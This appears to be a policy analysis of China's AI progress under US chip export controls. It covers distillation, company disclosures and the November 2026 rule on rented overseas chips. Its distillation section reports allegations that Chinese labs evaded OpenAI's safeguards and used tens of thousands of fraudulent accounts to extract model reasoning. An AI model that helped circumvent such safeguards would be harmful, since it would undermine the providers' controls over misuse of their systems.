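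Although a 27-fold saving looks more than large enough to solve the puzzle, the design narrows the gap only to the extent that Chinese developers use it better than American developers or push it further. American developers know the design too and probably use it, but they disclose little about their models.

Chinese companies may be improving their computing efficiency faster than American ones. Z.ai says that its GLM-5.4, released on 23 November with 750 billion parameters, matches models with two to three trillion. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company's computing efficiency in training and inference has been rising quickly every year, according to TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026). Neither statement shows whether American efficiency is rising more slowly. Chinese engineers have a stronger motive to save chips, but American companies have bigger computing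 bills and so also gain a great deal from each percentage point of efficiency.

### What a follower can skip

A company that comes second does not have to repeat the leader's mistakes. If the final training run is at most a fifth of the whole project, as Cunningham thinks, the leader spends at least four times as much on trying out designs and data, training small test versions and post-training as it does on that run.

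A follower that can skip half of the other four units uses three units instead of five, a saving of 1.7 times. Skipping all four would save a factor of five, which is enough on its own to turn a 17-month gap into a five-month one. No developer could skip them all, because it would still have to test how ideas work on its own data and chips. But a follower that skipped half and also put 2.7 times as large a share of its chips into flagship models as the Americans do would get the full factor of 4.5.

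Some of the knowledge comes from published papers and open-weight models, and some comes from seeing that a new kind of product works. Researchers also take ideas with them when they move. A former DeepSeek researcher leads the team behind Xiaomi's models, which tied with Moonshot's at the top of one open-weight ranking in April. This explanation fits the record well, since Chinese models have stayed several months behind through several rule changes without taking a lasting lead. But it is very hard to test, because companies don't disclose which experiments they decided not to run.

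### Distillation of American models

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. It appeals to developers short of chips because someone else's chips do the computing needed to produce those answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that an American model has to solve a difficult problem only once, and a Chinese team can then save the answer and train on it repeatedly.

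NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found that training on American models' output was routine in industry. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons step by step. They translated the answers with a smaller OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described generating training material with GPT-4.

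American companies allege that Chinese labs have extracted reasoning from their models on a far larger scale and less openly. OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek employees got around its safeguards to extract reasoning, and that the reasoning and phrasing of DeepSeek's R1 model resembled those of OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running campaigns with over 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It later counted almost 200 million suspicious exchanges and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among the likely participants, according to the Russian news report *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026). OpenAI also linked an attempt to extract hidden reasoning to people associated with Moonshot.

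Only the accusers can see the account records, and they compete with the companies they accuse. The committee found independent evidence that access is easy. A Chinese reseller called CloseAI, whose customers include Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, advertises "model distillation training" as a use for American models. Still, many people in China buy access to Claude for ordinary use, so the size of this grey market does not show how much distillation takes place.

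Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3 and credits changes to the model's architecture. In July, Chinese officials told American officials that distillation is a standard technique and that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. Distillation is legal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

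Sources disagree about how much distillation helps. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

If each of Anthropic's 200 million exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens, which is only an assumption, the total would be 0.4 trillion tokens. Meituan trained LongCat on more than 35 trillion. The distilled answers could then supply about 1% of the text for a pre-training run of that size, so they cannot replace the run or the chips it needs.

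They could be much more useful in post-training, where a modest amount of good material can greatly change a model. Lin reports that Kyle Chan, the Brookings analyst who expects limits on rented chips to hit the big pre-training runs, thinks barriers to distillation will affect updates of existing models sooner.

This autumn offers a partial test, because OpenAI and Anthropic have strengthened their defences against distillation. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November and did not. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, cites a person familiar with the matter who blames the delay partly on these better safeguards. Moonshot has reportedly started distilling models from Google and Meta instead. Washington's new rule on rented chips took effect only on 19 November, too late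 to have caused much of the original delay. If the source is right, losing access to American models' answers can delay a Chinese flagship even before its developer loses any chips, so not every Chinese delay is evidence of a chip shortage.

Distillation has another limit. Shanghai Jiao Tong's researchers warned that developers who rely on it too much come to depend on other people's breakthroughs, since a student model needs a teacher that is already better at the task. Distillation can therefore help explain why the gap is short and persistent, but it would be a poor way to close it altogether.

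### What Chinese companies say, and what they do

Feith cites leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek who have publicly called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint. Tencent's statements are the most useful because named executives made them to investors. In 2025 Tencent said a chip shortage was limiting the growth of its cloud business, since it kept chips for its own AI work and had fewer to rent to customers.

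On 18 November 2026, Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said the new American rule would not substantially hurt cloud revenue, because that business mostly runs finished models and Tencent's models can now run on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. But Lau said the rule would probably slow the company's next model, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*.

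Tencent attributed its weak revenue to gaming, not the chip rules, although companies that miss a forecast, as it just had, often blame others. It also volunteered that its flagship model would be late. Its shortage of chips for inference seems to have eased as well. The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* reports that chief executive Pony Ma said cloud growth had picked up partly because Tencent was assigning more computing power to customers. A year earlier, it had been assigning them less.

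Alibaba, by contrast, expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and not to regain its earlier pace until 2028. In a television interview summarised in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, blames American chip limits for delays to new models and slower cloud expansion. According to unnamed people familiar with its operations, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

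Price rises and limits on service are weaker evidence of a shortage. In April Moonshot raised the price of access to its Kimi K2.6 model by 58%, and Z.ai stopped automatically renewing its old subscription plans. A company that couldn't meet demand would make such changes, but so would one that had finished using low prices to gain market share, which is how China AI Dispatch interprets them. DeepSeek was offering a temporary 75% discount on V4-Pro at the time. Its recent limits on its chatbot are better evidence, since it reportedly imposed them to free chips for training.

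A writer for Understanding AI spent ten days in China with other writers and researchers, visiting Moonshot and several other leading companies. The writer also concluded that a shortage of computing power was holding Chinese AI back. But Chinese companies choose what they tell foreign guests, and mentioning a chip shortage makes their achievements look more impressive. They may also hope to convince American readers that the export controls are cruel or pointless.

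Companies' spending is hard to fake, and it suggests that China is short of suitable chips. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (The Irish Times, 2025) quotes two people who said that Chinese companies steadily increased their training in South-East Asia after Washington restricted the H20 chip in April 2025. Companies would have little reason to accept the delays and data restrictions of training abroad if they could get enough suitable chips at home. DeepSeek, which had an older stock of Nvidia chips, was the exception and trained in China.

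This also explains how China can have both idle chips and a shortage. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that much of the country's computing power is idle at any given moment, and that about two fifths of it is in clusters too small for the most advanced training. Companies are short of large clusters of good chips, and adding scattered or weaker chips would not help them much.

### Less money, and Beijing's own limits

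Chinese developers also earn and raise much less than American ones. Moonshot's latest funding round brought in $3.5 billion, while Anthropic's revenue runs at more than $65 billion a year. Even with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, Chinese developers would have had to pay for them, and their price war leaves them little profit.

Money probably did not limit K3, but it would soon limit Moonshot if the company tried to match an American rival's spending. Cunningham estimates that K3's final run took about 250,000 chip-days, or six million chip-hours. Renting a B300 cost a little over $7 an hour in late November, so the run would cost about $43 million at that price. If the final run was a fifth of the whole project's cost, the project would cost perhaps $215 million, which Moonshot can afford. A project ten times larger would cost over $2 billion, which is most of the company's latest funding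 round.

The largest Chinese companies have more money to spend. Tencent's capital spending was 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. Because Tencent could raise its spending so quickly, it was probably not short of cash in 2025, when it complained about chips. This is an inference from the timing, since the figures don't separate chips from buildings and other equipment.

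Beijing has caused part of the shortage, since few of the chips that Washington approved have reached the mainland. Feith suggests several possible reasons. Some Chinese officials may want to force developers to use Huawei's chips, others may be holding out for Blackwells, and some companies may already be getting better chips through smuggling or renting.

Still, Beijing's limits explain only a small part of the shortage. If all of the nearly 880,000 approved chips had arrived and each equaled one H100e, they would have raised the Institute for Progress's estimate of 4.6 million H100e by about a fifth. If computing power grows fivefold a year, that increase equals a little over one month of growth.

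The limits are better evidence of how serious Chinese officials think the shortage is. If they believed that chips would decide everything within a year or two, they would presumably take all they could get. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, defended buying H200s on the grounds that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". Beijing seems to think that imports are useful, but that it can do without most of them while Huawei grows.

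### What would Chinese developers have done with free access?

We can't measure the effect of the controls directly, because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have achieved without them. There is also no good baseline from before the controls, since the first rule dates from October 2022 and Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American models begins in 2023.

If Chinese companies had been able to get all the chips they wanted, they might have trained much larger models and caught up with American companies. Or they might have stayed a few months behind, still following American ideas, and used the extra chips to serve more customers at home and sell cloud services abroad. Moonshot and DeepSeek might have put less work into efficient designs. Beijing might also have limited imports anyway, as it did with the H20 and H200.

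People interpret the same gap differently depending on which of these assumptions they hold. When K3 came out about five months behind the best American models, anyone who had expected the controls to keep China years behind could call them a failure. Feith and the House committee can point to the smuggled chips, rented clusters and copied answers behind such models and conclude that China gets close only through holes in the controls, so a small gap is a reason to tighten them.

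A large gap is also hard to interpret. When flagship Chinese releases are delayed, as they have been this autumn, supporters of the controls take it as proof that the rules work. Critics can reply that American companies would have pulled ahead anyway because they have more money and their computing power is growing so fast, a point that even CNAS partly concedes. Chan expects the gap to widen for now, but thinks a forced switch to domestic chips could leave China's industry less exposed to American pressure later. If so, the controls could be judged a success in 2027 but a mistake by 2032.

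The trend over time doesn't settle the question either. The gap between American and Chinese AI shrank between early 2024 and mid-2026, while Washington was mostly adding restrictions. But smuggling and renting grew enormously over the same period, so Chinese developers were getting more American computing power as the rules got stricter. The gap could have narrowed because chips don't matter, or equally because they matter a great deal and China found ways to get them.

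Comparisons inside a single company avoid some of these problems, because the engineers, the budget and the access to American ideas stay the same and only the chips differ. The closest example is DeepSeek, which reportedly failed to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025 and went back to Nvidia chips. If the report is accurate, a Chinese developer without any Nvidia chips would have released its next model later or made a weaker one. This example would be a much better measure of the controls' effect if anyone knew how many months the failed attempt delayed DeepSeek.

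## What will the November 2026 rule on rented chips take away?

The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on 16 November 2026 restricts renting American chips to Chinese companies abroad. ChinaTalk's estimate suggests that if the rule stopped every such rental, China would lose about a third of the computing power it can use to train its most advanced models. The actual loss will probably be smaller, because BIS can license some rentals, middlemen will hide others, and the rule seems to leave out data centres inside the United States.

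The rule came out four days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over the scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. The scandal also included allegations of espionage, which remain unproven. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang about a week later under pressure from President Trump, according to ChinaTalk.

### What now needs a licence

Until November the controls depended mainly on who bought a chip and where it went. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes them also depend on who uses it. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule treats companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran,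 the same way.

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, added up over all the chips involved. BIS uses the same measure for single chips. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or about 300 B200s in 38 servers. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, calls the limit notably low. The Biden administration's diffusion rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. Will DePue roughly estimates that training Kimi K3 took 4,500 Blackwells, about 15 times the limit.

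BIS counts data centres that share workloads as one system, so an operator can't get around the limit by splitting a customer's chips between neighbouring buildings. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s at each of many unconnected sites. But holding the 1.2 million H100e that ChinaTalk thinks China rents for advanced work would take about 1,700 such sites, and no single site would have enough chips to train a leading model.

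A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so ByteDance cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

Sellers have to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers and who owns them. They can no longer protect themselves by not asking for this information, because if the data centre can't or won't supply it, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

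The controls also apply after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents them to Tencent, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this applies even if the owner had no part in the original shipment or the chips are built into a foreign-made server.

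BIS will review applications case by case and has not listed the factors it will consider. It expects about a hundred more applications a year.

Data centres that were already renting more than the limit to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. Those that don't "face future export restrictions". That threat matters much more to an operator that wants to expand than to one that already has all the chips it needs. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition the licence would exempt an operator from. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

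### Five countries and the foundries

Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever the chips are for, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The exemption doesn't cover renting to Chinese customers, so Oracle can send chips to its site on the Indonesian island of Batam without a country licence, but needs a licence to rent more than the limit to a Chinese tenant there. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing.

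Another part of the rule covers chips that Chinese companies design and foreign factories make. Foundries such as TSMC must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show that it isn't. Until November, foundries and packaging companies could themselves clear some chips for Chinese designers without a licence. ChinaTalk calls this a self-certification loophole and says the rule closes it. Feith had warned the Senate about such a gap in June.

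The foundry change affects more than AI chips. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most phone chips eventually, but slowly, and has not tried to estimate how much computing power China will lose to the foundry change. Companies with no link to China are affected too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns of immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers that BIS has not already approved.

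### Recommendation systems and data centres in Virginia

A data centre needs no licence if its Chinese customers use the chips only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content but doesn't generate anything new. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. This exemption could matter a lot in Johor, because DayOne's main customer there is probably ByteDance, which runs one of the world's best-known recommendation systems. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the exemption, if read broadly, could become "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

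BIS has a way to test such claims, because recommendation takes relatively few chips. Nick Corvino estimated for ChinaTalk that all Chinese recommendation systems keep about 30,000 H100e busy. Even if TikTok's services outside China need several times as much, that would account for a small part of the 1.2 million H100e rented. It is also unclear whether the exemption will last. Katten points out that the rule's introductory text gives operators serving recommendation systems only 90 days before they need a licence, while the regulation itself exempts them.

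Data centres inside the United States are probably a bigger gap. BIS refers to data centres "wherever located" in one passage and to "overseas" or "foreign" ones in others. But the licence requirement applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country, and a chip that stays in Virginia is neither exported nor transferred abroad. ChinaTalk reads the rule as leaving these data centres out and expects BIS to clarify this. Until then, a Chinese company that loses its servers in Johor could look for replacements in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. American cloud companies might refuse such customers, as Oracle did when it cancelled Tencent's lease, but the rule doesn't seem to require them to.

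### Will Washington enforce it?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule but did not write it. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

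The agency that now has to enforce the rule may therefore not have wanted it. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, recounts press reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and then delayed blacklisting the company for months. No official inquiry has confirmed those reports, and the department blacklisted Megaspeed a week after the rule came out. ChinaTalk considers enforcement an open question now that Huang is back at Nvidia.

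Congress seems to want the rule to work, judging by the response of John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He welcomed it as "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

Operators could also challenge the rule in court and cite BIS's own past positions against it. BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale notes that BIS had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new law to regulate remote access. The bill would settle whether BIS has that authority, but it has not become law, and it lapses when the new Congress meets in January.

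BIS can also change the rule. It took effect on 19 November as an interim rule, and the agency is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

### How many months would it cost China?

ChinaTalk has published the most explicit forecast, which measures the rule's effect as a delay. If Chinese companies reach a level of computing power in June that they would otherwise have reached in March, the rule has delayed them by three months. The forecast covers only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, including rented ones. It doesn't cover the quality of Chinese AI models, which ChinaTalk expects to suffer less because developers can follow American ideas, distil American models or even steal them.

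In ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops adds a little over a month to China's delay by the end of 2028. Stopping half would therefore add five or six months, and stopping all of it would add about a year if the relationship holds that far.

The largest unknown is how much rented computing power the rule will stop, which accounts for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results. That depends on how many rentals the rule covers, how many licences BIS grants and how much capacity leaks back to Chinese users through intermediaries. If the rule covers 95% of the rented computing power, BIS refuses licences for 70% of that, and 30% of the refused capacity leaks back, the rule would stop 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 47%. With the same coverage, if BIS refused only 30% and half of that leaked back, the rule would stop 14%, which is worth less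 than two months. These shares are invented for illustration, but none is implausible, and the outcome depends heavily on officials who have not yet decided a case.

If rentals stopped completely, a simple calculation gives a shorter delay than ChinaTalk's model. Without the rented third, China would have to increase its remaining computing power 1.5-fold to get back to where it was. At the 2.5-fold annual growth in worldwide chip sales, that would take about five months, not a year. ChinaTalk must be assuming that rentals would have grown faster than China's other sources, or that China's total grows more slowly than the world's. Both assumptions are reasonable. The Institute for Progress expected the rented share to rise from 24% to 31% during 2027 if the rules stayed the same, and it forecast that China's total would grow only 1.9-fold.

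The effect on the gap between Chinese and American models should be even smaller. American developers increase the computation used to train their best models about fivefold a year, so a rival with two-thirds as much computation would be about three months behind. Chinese developers have also stayed closer to the frontier than expected from their computing power. However, ChinaTalk notes that a company needs chips to serve a distilled or stolen model to large numbers of users, and the limit is low enough to apply to large services of that kind.

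The Institute for Progress's much-quoted figure of 45% is the share of China's computing power that is either rented (24%) or smuggled (22%), with the one-point difference presumably due to rounding. The figure appeared in the Wall Street Journal on 26 November, and *KI-Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German investment site, relays it from a Korean newspaper's summary. The German article describes it as 45% of the computing power that China obtained by getting around the rules, which can't be right, because the institute had already estimated in October that 24% of China's total was rented.

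The 22% smuggled share is plausible. It comes to about 1 million of the institute's total of 4.6 million H100e, close to what Epoch AI's estimate would reach by now if smuggling had continued at its 2025 pace.

But the 45% is the share exposed to the new rule and to tougher action against smuggling, and China won't lose all of it. BIS can cut off a rented chip in Malaysia by threatening the operator's future supplies, but it can't retrieve smuggled chips from a data centre in Inner Mongolia, so those already in China will keep working. The licences for the five countries could slow new smuggling, which matters more each year as older chips become a smaller part of the total.

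Rhodium Group projects how many times more computing power the United States will have in 2030 than Chinese companies can use. In its first scenario, Trump makes deals with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent from the big American cloud companies. In its second, Washington enforces the rental rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Each scenario has two outcomes, depending on how fast China's own chip production grows.

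| Scenario | American lead in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement would more than triple the American lead in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly, but less than double it if production grows fast. Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei will make about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028 suggests slow growth. If that is right, controls on memory and chipmaking machines strengthen the rental rule by keeping China from replacing the rented chips with its own. Rhodium thinks a muddled course between the two scenarios is more likely than either, partly because fear of Chinese retaliation will hold Washington back.

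### The first weeks

Chinese companies expected the rule, and some had asked data centre operators abroad about reserving capacity, Reuters reported on 12 November, citing three unnamed people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). If the companies did reserve capacity, it may not help them much. Buyers who stockpiled chips before an earlier ban kept them, but a rental contract signed in early November needs a licence by February like any other.

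The clearest effect so far is on new supplies. Nvidia has asked its partners to stop delivering servers with its AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to the German article, which cites the Financial Times. Dell and Supermicro have told customers they will not release orders. It is unclear how long the halt will last. One cloud provider told the newspaper that nobody knew how to apply for the licence, although the 90 days had already begun.

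The halt will also hurt buyers with no Chinese customers, so it reflects suppliers' caution rather than any refusal by BIS. It could still slow Chinese companies, because much of this year's growth in rented computing power came from new capacity in Johor and Batam.

The rule also gives lenders reason to hesitate. Katten advises them to add export control checks before lending to data centres and to treat a breach of the rule as a possible default. A project like Aolani's bank-financed plan to supply ByteDance would now have to satisfy the banks as well as BIS.

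Statements from Chinese companies are harder to interpret. Tencent expects its next model to take longer but its cloud revenue to hold up, while Alibaba expects slower cloud growth. Moonshot's Kimi K4 may not appear until mid-2027, according to the German article's summary of Reuters reporting. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is also late, but probably more because of American companies' defences against distillation than because of the rule.

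### How to tell whether the rule binds

Little evidence will be available before 17 February, since existing rentals can continue until then. After that, the most useful evidence will be the number of licences BIS has granted. BIS normally keeps such records confidential, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the H200 approvals in November and could release these too. If BIS has licensed most of the large Johor rentals, or lets the deadline pass without acting against unlicensed operators, the rule will have changed very little. The reports that suppliers must file for recommendation systems would show how much of the capacity has moved into the exemption for those systems.

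Epoch AI's tracking of data centres provides a way to check the rule's effect without relying on the government. If the rule restricts Chinese companies' access in practice, either this year's rapid growth at the sites in Johor and Batam with probable Chinese tenants should stop, or other customers should take over the space. DayOne's accounts should also show a smaller share of revenue from the customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance.

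If the rule causes a shortage, renting a Blackwell in China should become more expensive relative to Europe, and the price of smuggled servers should rise. If prices in China hardly move, Chinese companies have probably found other suppliers, whether smugglers or data centres in Virginia. A rise in server exports to China from countries outside the five would also suggest smuggling.

Evidence from Chinese models will come last. The largest training runs take two to three months and post-training follows, so most models released before the spring will have had their main training before the deadline. DePue's method can show whether later models still start their training on Blackwells. Comparing companies would be more informative. Moonshot mostly rents its chips and ByteDance has the largest known rented clusters, while DeepSeek owns much of its hardware and is reportedly training its next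 flagship on Huawei chips. All three face the same defences against distillation, so if Moonshot and ByteDance slow down and DeepSeek doesn't, the rule is the most likely reason.
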